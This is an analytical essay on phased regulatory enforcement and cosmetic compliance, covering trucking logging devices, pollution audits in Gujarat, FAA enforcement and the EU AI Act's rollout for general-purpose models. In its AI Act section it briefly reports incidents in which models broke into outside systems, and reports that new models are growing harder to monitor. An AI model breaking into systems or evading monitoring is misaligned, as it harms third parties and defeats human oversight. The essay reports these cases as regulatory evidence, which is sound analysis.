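Speeding is the most likely explanation. Drivers who can no longer work extra hours can still earn more by driving faster, and the device did nothing to prevent that. Between the same months of 2017 and 2018, owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations, which include speeding and following too closely, rose from 248 to 356 a week, while those of large carriers rose by only 6.5 percent. If owner-operators' violations would otherwise have risen at the same rate, they would have reached about 264 a week, so the mandate may have caused the other 92 or so. The published study, which adjusts for other differences, puts the increase for single-truck carriers at 26 percent, according to a summary by the University of Arkansas. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a criminology term for offenders switching to offences that nobody is monitoring.

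This account calls for caution because the researchers had no mileage figures for individual carriers and did not know who was at fault in each crash. They adjusted for total freight spending and for the number of registered carriers, but if small carriers took a larger share of the freight in 2018, they would have had more crashes without driving any worse. Recorded speeding also depends on how many officers are looking for it.

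Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, told the trucking magazine CCJ that speeding violations had fallen dramatically industry-wide. He compared the eight months before April 1, 2018 with the eight months after. The two periods cover different seasons, and the first includes the light-enforcement period, when most small carriers already had devices, so his comparison is weak evidence about what happened in December. He may still be right that large fleets slowed down. Many carriers bought speed-tracking software along with their devices, and drivers have a reason to watch their speed when a dispatcher can see it, but owner-operators have no dispatcher.

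Even a perfect device might not have prevented many deaths. A federal study found that fatigue was a factor in crashes that killed an average of 85 people a year between 2005 and 2009, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. The forecast of 26 lives saved was nearly a third of that number. FreightWaves also reported that fatal truck crashes per mile rose by 5.4 percent between 2016 and 2020, but so much else changed in those years, including the pandemic, that the rise can't be attributed to the devices. FMCSA declined to comment on the record when FreightWaves asked about the rule's effect.

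The phased start worked as an introduction to the rule. Nearly every truck got a device and hours violations fell by half, which a regulator tracking only those violations would have recorded as a clear success. But roads appear to have been no safer, for reasons that had more to do with how truckers earn their living than with the timing of the penalties.

### When waiting pays

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, explains why firms with two years' notice begin in the last three months. A firm needs a compliance system that costs 500,000 and takes eight months to build. Each month it delays starting saves it 1 percent of the cost, or 5,000, since it can use the money elsewhere. Once the rule carries penalties, a firm without the system has a 5 percent chance each month of a 200,000 fine, so each month of lateness costs it 10,000 on average.

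The firm reaches the last moment at which it can still finish on time. If it waits another month, it saves 5,000 for certain and will be a month late, which costs 10,000 unless the regulator postpones the date. Let q be the chance of a postponement, as the firm sees it. Waiting pays if

5,000 > (1 − q) × 10,000

which is true when q is above one half. A firm that thinks the date will probably hold starts on time, and one that thinks it will probably move does not.

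In general the firm starts on time as long as q is no higher than

1 − (monthly saving ÷ expected monthly fine)

If the fine doubles to 400,000, the firm starts on time unless it puts the chance of postponement above three quarters. If inspections become half as frequent, the expected fine drops to 5,000 a month, and the firm gains nothing by starting on time, even if it is certain of the date. A credible date therefore can't make up for a weak penalty. If the firm expects the system to get cheaper next year, or doesn't yet know what the technical standard will require, waiting is worth more than 5,000 a month, and a smaller chance of postponement is enough to make it delay.

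Hardly anything in this calculation depends on how much notice the firm had. If the regulator announces the rule 24 months ahead instead of 12, the firm still begins eight months before the date. It gains 60,000 by keeping its money for another year, and the public waits a year longer for protection. A penalty-free period has the same effect, because the firm counts its eight months back from the day fines begin.

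As the model predicts, the truckers waited until the last few months. But it also predicts that those who did not mind breaking the rule would wait until late March, and inspections show that most truckers had devices by the winter. One explanation is that states could still impose fines. Another is that carriers' customers may have wanted them to comply regardless of when federal penalties started. And some truckers presumably obeyed the rule simply because it had become law.

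In the model, the chance of a postponement is fixed, although firms can raise it by not preparing. If most of an industry is unready, enforcing the rule on time would stop much of its business, so the regulator has a reason to give way, and firms that foresee this have less reason to prepare. A mild case occurred in November 2017, when much of the industry was plainly behind. Officials insisted that the deadline would hold, but dropped the safety-score points in the same announcement. Each concession also gives firms a reason to expect another, which is a drawback of postponing any date, as the European Union has done with its duties for high-risk AI systems.

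### Extra months for a firm that is learning

Extra time could be worth more to a firm that doesn't yet know how to comply. Suppose the costs are the same, but a first attempt takes four months and may fail, in which case the firm needs four more. Starting eight months ahead guarantees that it finishes on time, but costs it four months of savings, or 20,000. If it starts four months ahead and the first attempt fails, it finishes four months late, which costs 40,000 in expected fines. So the firm starts eight months ahead only if it thinks the first attempt is more likely than not to fail.

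Adding a four-month penalty-free period lets the firm start four months ahead, fail, and repair the system without a fine. This helps the firm but does not make anyone safer. A cautious firm that would have started eight months ahead and been ready on the first day no longer has a reason to start that early.

The penalty-free period helps only if the firm can learn something during it that it could not have learned before. An inspector might point out a fault that no leaflet mentioned, so that the second attempt takes two months instead of four. The firm might also discover how its staff behave once the duty is in force. This learning requires officials to visit and explain during the period. A regulator that suspends inspections along with fines gives the firm more time but no new information.

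Truck drivers had to show officers how their devices worked and send them the data, and Florida's enforcement chief said his officers had as much to learn as the drivers. Fifteen weeks was not enough to solve the problems. In 2019, more than a year into strict enforcement, DeLorenzo put the success rate for data transfers at 80 percent.

### Mortgage lenders and vegetable farms

Two other American regulators also began gently at about the same time, but they left much less evidence. In October 2015, after an administrative error delayed the start from August, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises lenders, replaced the overlapping forms that mortgage borrowers received with two new ones, a cost estimate and a final statement before closing. The Bureau's director told lenders that the first examinations would aim to diagnose and correct mistakes rather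 than punish them, and he set no date for that approach to end.

That December the credit-rating agency Moody's reported that firms that check loans for investors had informally found errors, most of them technical, in more than 90 percent of the early loans they reviewed. In 2017 the Bureau reported that the lenders it had examined had mostly put the new forms into use effectively. It also described violations, such as charges at closing that exceeded the estimate by more than the rule allowed, but did not say how often they occurred. The two accounts can't be used as a before-and-after comparison, because the loan checkers counted any flaw in a document, while the examiners judged how well whole companies had managed the change.

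Lenders also had to worry about investors, who could refuse to buy a loan with faulty papers, and borrowers, who could still sue. Every lender started on the same day, so there is no group that faced strict examinations from the outset to compare against. Improvement by 2017 could therefore have come from the gentle examinations, the investors, or two years of practice with the forms.

The Food and Drug Administration waited longer before inspecting farms. Its produce safety rule set the first federal standards for growing and packing fruit and vegetables, covering areas such as worker hygiene, manure and equipment cleaning. The largest farms had to comply from January 2018, but the agency put off routine inspections until spring 2019 so that farmers and state inspectors could get training. Smaller farms got one or two more years. In the meantime, state officials and agricultural advisers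 offered free readiness reviews, in which they walked round a farm with its owner and discussed what an inspector would look for.

For more than a year, the duty applied but nobody routinely checked compliance. This was a real penalty-free period, but postponing the inspections also removed the obvious source of data about it. The first routine visits came after the training, so they could not establish how farms had been working beforehand. Comparing farms that asked for a readiness review with those that did not would suffer from the selection effect, because the first group had chosen to ask. Comparing large farms with small ones, whose dates came later, would mix up the effect of timing with the effect of size. Illness from contaminated produce, which the rule exists to prevent, is even harder to use as a measure because investigators trace few cases of food poisoning to a particular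 farm. The agency could have obtained a baseline by inspecting a random sample of farms in 2018 without penalising any of them, much as EPA's staff visited the Massachusetts body shops.

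## How compliance becomes cosmetic

A regulator that has suspended its fines still wants to know whether firms are preparing, and asking for documents is the quickest way to find out. An inspector can read a firm's written policy in minutes but needs months to learn whether injuries are falling. Compliance can become cosmetic when the regulator treats the documents as proof that firms are preparing. Sociologists and legal scholars worked out how this happens mainly by studying US employment and corporate law. Other researchers tested for it at chemical plants and textile mills.

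### A standard that firms write themselves

The process starts with a vague legal duty. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred US employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. But it did not clearly define discrimination, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in a summary of work by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. Employers had to settle the meaning themselves, and they responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as written rules, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman traced the spread of these "symbolic structures" in a survey of 346 organisations, published in 1992. These structures are not always empty. A grievance procedure may settle real complaints, but it makes an employer look attentive to the law even if it settles none.

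Judges and regulators then have to decide whether a firm has complied, and the structures are the easiest evidence to find. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) argues that US judges came to defer to them, and that firms therefore helped to shape the standard that courts applied to them. Personnel managers and lawyers had told employers that a grievance procedure would protect them in court, though the courts had given little reason to think so at the time. Employers adopted the procedures, and judges grew used to seeing them in respectable companies. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure.

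The same thing could happen under a safety rule that asks for "appropriate" measures. Suppose 30 of 100 firms name a safety officer and adopt a policy in the first year. Inspectors have nothing more definite to look for, so they record both as good signs, and the trade association circulates a template. By the third year, 90 firms have an officer and a policy. An inspector who now wants a firm to change its machinery must explain why what 90 firms do is not appropriate. A guidance-first phase may speed this up, because the regulator collects examples of good practice from early compliers while no disputed case reaches a court.

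In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Krawiec found a similar weakness in US law. In fields from environmental law to health care, a company accused of wrongdoing can reduce or escape liability by showing that it has an "effective" internal compliance structure. Krawiec found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not. She blamed gaps in the law, which companies and the compliance profession fill in ways that suit them. The result is too little deterrence for the public and heavy spending by companies on programmes that do not work.

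Some invented numbers show why a firm might choose the paper version. Without any programme, it expects to pay $300,000 in penalties. A binder of policies costs $50,000 and changes nothing on the shop floor. A working programme costs $200,000 and prevents three-quarters of violations. If the regulator halves the penalty for any firm with a programme, the binder leaves the firm with a total cost of $200,000:

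50,000 + (300,000 ÷ 2) = 200,000

The working programme costs the firm more, because it saves little once the penalties are already low:

200,000 + (300,000 ÷ 4 ÷ 2) = 237,500

If the regulator could tell a binder from a working programme and gave the discount only for the working programme, the binder would cost $350,000 in total and the working programme would be the cheapest choice. So whether the discount does good or harm depends on how well the regulator can judge a programme beyond its documents.

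### Six years of Responsible Care

Defenders of paper systems reasonably reply that paper usually has to come first. A new officer needs a policy before she can point out that someone is ignoring it, and having the job gives her a reason to make it matter. Firms that meet to discuss a written code may also learn better methods from each other. On this view, an inspector who finds only documents in the first year has come too early to tell whether the system will work.

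In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US chemical industry's main trade association, created a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's reputation had collapsed after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member company had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to have certain functions and specialist staff, but set no pollution targets. One code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper.

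Under Responsible Care, companies graded their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. By the time of the study, the association had not expelled any company for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The program therefore relied on little except peer pressure to enforce its promises, much like most of AI developers' voluntary safety commitments.

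*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with the rest of the industry, using the toxic emissions reports that US manufacturers must file with EPA each year. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous a spill would be, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

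The companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others of their size and type. Some may have joined to get help, and others to deflect criticism. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped non-members more, by drawing public attention to them.

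The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is weaker than the evidence that it failed to speed it up. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and other firms was no longer statistically significant. But that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it would have trouble detecting any effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. None of these problems would easily hide a large benefit, and six years is long enough for members' practices to have caught up with their written commitments, if that was going to happen without outside pressure.

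By 2002 the industry had responded by replacing the old codes with a new management system and requiring outside verification of a new security programme, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later said that successful programmes face pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and have clear and impartial evaluation. The US nuclear industry had both. Its own institute inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

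### When a promise to self-police holds

Outside pressure also seems to affect whether individual firms keep their commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants that had committed to finding and disclosing their own violations under EPA's Audit Policy were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if the plants had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

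The combination is surprising because close inspection and threats usually go together. Short and Toffel argue that a plant that volunteers may feel bound by its promise, and that being watched reinforces this feeling, whereas a plant that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's article about the study, reports Short's view that activists can do some of the watching. However, all the plants remained subject to ordinary penalties, so the study does not show that watching works when no penalty could follow. It suggests that, during a guidance-first phase, suspending fines does less damage than suspending inspections.

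Toffel and Short looked at accidents rather than compliance. Plants that committed to self-policing went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators began to scrutinise them less. Both changes appeared clearly only among plants with clean records. A commitment was therefore a useful sign of future behaviour only when it came from one of these plants, and regulators seem to have recognised this. Plants chose whether to commit, so selection may explain part of the difference.

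### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside audits, an obvious remedy for cosmetic compliance, can become cosmetic themselves. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure their air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but sampling and testing alone cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the samples. Plants met the formal requirement, but the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and hardly examined them.

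For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change how auditors were assigned and paid at about half of 473 plants, selected at random. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

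The repeat visits showed how misleading audits were when plants chose their own auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to plants that still did so. Auditors had reported 93 percent of those plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors put nearly three-quarters of their readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Any one of the auditors' readings could look plausible, and the false reporting was detectable only because so many fell just under the limit.

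Auditors working under the new terms were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better people. Reports under the new terms still clustered below the limit more than the repeat readings did.

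Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had good reason to respond, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large breaches and had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. Better information might have done little if the regulator had never punished anyone.

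Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes as a package, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from better pay or the repeat visits. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks, and an auditor who depends on plants for future work still gains from a reputation for leniency. According to J-PAL, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software to prevent officials and auditors from choosing the pairings.

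### Corrective action at the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run one of the largest experiments in replacing penalties with help, but in a form that makes its effects hard to see. In June 2015 it told inspectors to stop treating a fine as the normal response to an honest mistake. If an airline or pilot had broken a rule because of a flawed procedure or a misunderstanding, the inspector was to agree on a correction with them, such as retraining staff or rewriting the procedure. The FAA kept enforcement for deliberate or reckless conduct and for anyone unwilling or unable to comply. The reasoning is strong in aviation because regulators depend on people to report errors before they cause a crash, and people who expect punishment keep quiet.

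The approach works only if the correction addresses the cause of the problem. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that enforcement actions had declined since the change five years earlier, but that the FAA had not evaluated whether the new approach improved safety. The agency had closed many cases under the new approach, but no office was responsible for evaluating its effect.

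In a 2021 audit of maintenance at American Airlines, the transport department's inspector general found that FAA inspectors had accepted explanations that missed the true root cause in more than nine out of ten sampled violations. Inspectors had also closed cases before the airline made the corrections it had promised. They had come to check whether the airline had filled in the root-cause box on a form, not whether its answer was right. The audit covered only one airline, and people can disagree about the "true" cause of a maintenance error, but the figure is high enough that the finding would hold even if many of the cases were disputed.

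Fatal airline accidents are too rare to show whether the 2015 change made flying safer or more dangerous. The FAA would have needed to track something that happens more often, such as the same fault returning after an inspector closed the case.

### When more violations are good news

The FAA's dependence on voluntary reports points to a problem with counting violations, because a firm that starts looking for its own mistakes will find more of them. Suppose a hypothetical plant must file 100 test results a year, of which 10 exceed its limit. In the first year it files 66 results and leaves out half of the bad ones, so the regulator records 5 violations. The next year it reduces the true number to 8 and files everything. The plant pollutes less, but its recorded violations rise by 60 percent.

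Ohio's online system for wastewater reports, introduced at the end of 2007, may have had a milder effect of this kind. Plants entered their figures through a guided form. If a figure exceeded the permit limit, the system emailed the plant within 24 hours so that it could correct a typing error or learn what to do about a real violation. According to an EPA case study, errors fell from about 50,000 a month to 5,000.

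The comparison with Indiana in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* covers almost 1,600 Ohio facilities and just over 800 across the border:

| Measure | Ohio, 2005 | Ohio, 2012 | Indiana, 2005 | Indiana, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharges fully reported | 66% | 75% | 89% | 85% |
| Reports showing a violation | 2.7% | 2.2% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
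| Suspended solids, as a share of the permit limit | 59% | 41% | 42% | 37% |

Ohio's violation rate fell, but Indiana's fell much further. The researchers estimate that the system raised Ohio's reported violations by about one percentage point relative to Indiana's. They also estimate that it cut discharges of suspended solids, relative to the permit limit, by roughly a third of their 2005 level. The reduction for oxygen-depleting waste was smaller and not always statistically significant. Most of the improvement in pollution came from small dischargers, which regulators had watched less closely before.

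Ohio did worse than neighbouring Indiana on violations but better on water quality. Fuller reporting may explain part of the difference. The researchers also suggest that Ohio's inspectors used the better data to concentrate on plants with recent violations, where they were likely to find more. A comparison of two states cannot rule out that Indiana's violations fell for reasons specific to that state.

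Rising reports can be bad news, but they are encouraging when harm is stable or falling and the firm itself is finding most of the problems. Falling reports deserve the same suspicion. In trucking, violations of the hours rules halved, but crashes did not fall.

### Signs that a firm has learned something

Unannounced tests are the best-supported way to tell safety capacity from show. In Gujarat even honest auditors booked their visits in advance, which gave a plant time to switch on its filters, and the surprise repeat visits did not. They can also be cheap, because a regulator does not need to check everything. If each of ten visits by an auditor has a one-in-five chance of a repeat, the chance that at least one is repeated is

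1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The same logic applies within a firm. An inspector learns more by asking a randomly chosen worker to shut down a machine safely than by reading the shutdown procedure. Watching the worker also avoids the problem EPA had with body shop owners, some of whom gave inaccurate answers by telephone.

Incident trends need more interpretation. In a firm that is building capacity, reports of near misses and minor faults should rise at first, while serious injuries or spills stay level or fall. If minor reports dwindle while serious incidents continue, minor problems are probably going unreported. A small firm may have too few incidents to show a trend, so an inspector there would do better to watch how people work.

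There is less direct evidence for budgets and authority as signs of safety capacity, but they are hard to fake for long. Responsible Care required firms to employ specialists but did not require anyone to listen to them. An inspector could ask when the safety officer last stopped a job or delayed a delivery, what the interruption cost, and who could have overruled her. A firm whose officer has never stopped anything may be very safe, so the answers are most useful alongside the incident record. The budget is also useful if it separates spending on equipment, repairs and staff time from spending on consultants and documents.

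Someone has to return to find out whether a firm has kept its new practices, preferably unannounced and after the outside adviser has left. The Indian textile mills lost many of their new practices, often because a manager had left, so a return visit should include talking to people who joined after the training. If a new operator knows why the dust extractor has to run and can show when someone last cleaned its filter, the firm has kept the routine without the person who first taught it.

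## The European Union's phased rules for AI

The European Union's AI Act includes both of the delays that American regulators used, a notice period and a penalty-free period, but for different firms. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their products, had a one-year penalty-free period that ended on August 2, 2026. Firms that supply or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring had a notice period that was due to end on the same day, but the Union extended it six days before then.

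The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the others. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, as Cooley notes, and its duties start in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *AI Act* page, National Law Review and an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai by 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*:

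| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers over those developers; duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2, 2026) |
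| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2, 2027) |

The order of the phases makes sense. A firm can stop a banned practice without building anything, and the developers of general-purpose models are few and answer to one regulator. The high-risk rules cover far more firms and depend on technical standards and national inspectors that the Union and its member states still had to put in place.

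### A year without fines or inspections

From August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Commission counted a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it could generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of the most advanced models also had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control over the model.

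The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year, because its powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines all began in August 2026. In the United States, by contrast, OSHA's inspectors could still take air samples during the thirty days when the agency was helping employers comply with the silica rule, and truck inspectors recorded missing devices from the first day. The EU had suspended both inspections and fines, and Short and Toffel's study of self-policing suggests that suspending inspections does more damage than suspending fines.

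Advice was easier to get. The Commission published guidelines on who the rules covered and a template for the training-data summary. It opened a service desk for questions and ran the AI Pact, which invited firms to meet the Act's main duties early. Its most detailed guidance was a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, 23 days before the duties began.

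Signing the code was voluntary and brought lighter treatment. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they followed the code. Other developers had to show compliance some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the code, and could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. If a signatory had not carried out every commitment straight after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and work with it.

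The Commission's example was cybersecurity, where the allowance is reasonable because a company cannot rebuild its defences in 23 days. But OSHA's good-faith test lasted thirty days, and the Commission set no end date for its own. Signatories can also withdraw at any time. The arrangement carries the same risk as penalty discounts for compliance programmes. It helps only if the Commission can distinguish developers that follow the code from those that have only signed it, and the Commission could not demand documents that would help it do this until August 2026.

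### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, claiming that the code restricted innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese developer was on the list, according to TechInformed.

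By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 companies plus xAI. It still included Anthropic and all the large developers that signed in 2025.

Signing the code is a poor guide to which developers were ready. The chapter that xAI accepted is the most demanding of the three, and the ones it refused are mostly about disclosure, so its choice reflects its attitude to publishing information more than its safety work. Meta's refusal did not release it from any legal duty. Any comparison of signatories with other developers would also suffer from a selection effect, because companies that already followed most of the code had the least to lose by signing.

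### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

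The copyright requests are the best evidence of readiness. Publishing a summary of training data is one of the simplest duties in the Act, and the Commission had supplied the form. Euractiv reported that, a year later, many developers had published only sketchy information or none. The Commission wrote to those that had not published the form or had not answered its informal questions. The list of signatories had only 22 names, including xAI, so at least nine of the companies that received these requests were not on it.

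Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for large developers, which have lawyers and had the template for a year. Kagan and Scholz's other two types fit better. Some developers may think the duty unreasonable, and others may have calculated that describing their data would help copyright owners sue them, while leaving the form blank would carry no penalty until August 2026. Some of the missing summaries may not have been late, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into line. Euractiv did not count how many developers had published nothing, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

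The security questions are harder to interpret. After a year of duties and months of dialogue, the Commission may still not have known how developers protected their models. Or it may have heard the answers informally and wanted formal ones, which carry a penalty if they are misleading.

The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, described supervision before August as "very cooperative". He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers to have checked whether the rules cover them, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or complied with its chapters in another way. Most of this is paperwork, which a developer can complete without changing how it tests or guards a model.

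### From questions to sanctions

The Commission's powers resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The AI Office can begin with an informal dialogue. If the Commission then makes a formal request, *Article 91* requires it to state the legal basis, purpose and deadline. If a developer does not answer, the Commission can ask again and then fine it for failing to respond. The next levels are evaluations of the model, orders to take specific measures, and fines for breaking the rules themselves. At the top, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

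On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In practice, the Commission was still gathering information in mid-October. It had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into outside systems, and had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

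*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month three policy organisations, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, published an open letter urging EU leaders to go beyond requests and use every step up to fines and removal from the market.

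One case involving OpenAI, a signatory, counts against the good-faith approach. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Brussels has admitted that the company failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for this because it happened during the penalty-free period.

### How credible the threat is

*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. D is therefore high in Heyes's formula, and losing access to the European market would cost some developers more than the fine.

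The other half of the formula, the chance of detection, is less certain. The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), but the industry it oversees is also small. EPA could visit only a tiny fraction of renovation firms, while the Commission questioned more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its powers. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that the regulator will ask about its practices, but much less sure that 36 people would discover a false or flattering answer.

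The open letter's signatories similarly asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. EPA's experience with body shops, where inaccurate answers were a bigger problem than missing ones, suggests they are right to worry.

On paper, the Commission can already make such checks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's source code and weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It can also ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there are initial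 signs of an infringement. Before it fines a developer for breaking the rules, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

The regulation also avoids the main flaw in Gujarat's audits, where polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors. The Commission appoints any outside evaluator, though the developer can object. It must consider whether that person has had contracts with AI developers during at least the previous twelve months. The evaluations will be less of a surprise than Gujarat's repeat visits, because the Commission must request access first. These rules took effect on August 10, 2026, eight days after the powers they govern, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

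It is also unclear how far the threat reaches. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that found the Act generally exempts testing before release. Taking a model off the market is not a sanction if the developer has not yet released it, and Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about an unreleased model.

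Politicians who support the Act want faster enforcement. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on it, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, money and technical expertise. The German conservative Axel Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission could reply that three months is not long, and that a regulator that issues fines before it understands an industry may lose in court. But a fine need not be large to change how other firms behave, as Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills suggests. A developer's failure to publish a training-data summary would be easy to prove, and other developers would notice an early fine for it.

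### The dispute over the high-risk delay

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties on November 19, 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It argued, as industry had, that firms could not comply with rules whose technical details were missing. In EU product law, a firm that follows an official European standard can generally presume that it meets the matching legal duty. The standards for high-risk AI were late, and without them a maker of recruitment software would know that its system had to be accurate, but not how to test it or what result would be good enough. Many countries also lacked a working authority to answer such questions.

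Critics replied that the delay rewarded the firms that had waited. The hypothetical firm in the trucking example saves 5,000 for each month it puts off building its compliance system. The delay gave stand-alone systems sixteen more months, so a firm like this that had done nothing would gain 80,000 and could build its system to the finished standards. A firm that had prepared on time had paid early and might have to redo some of the work.

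The way the Union made the change was worse than the delay itself. A firm that needed eight months to prepare for August 2, 2026 would have had to start at the beginning of December 2025, about two weeks after the Commission proposed more time. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote, did not adopt the amendment until June 29. It appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, "at the very last minute", as the law firm Garrigues put it. For eight months, firms had to guess whether the date would move, and those that prepared for the original date lost out.

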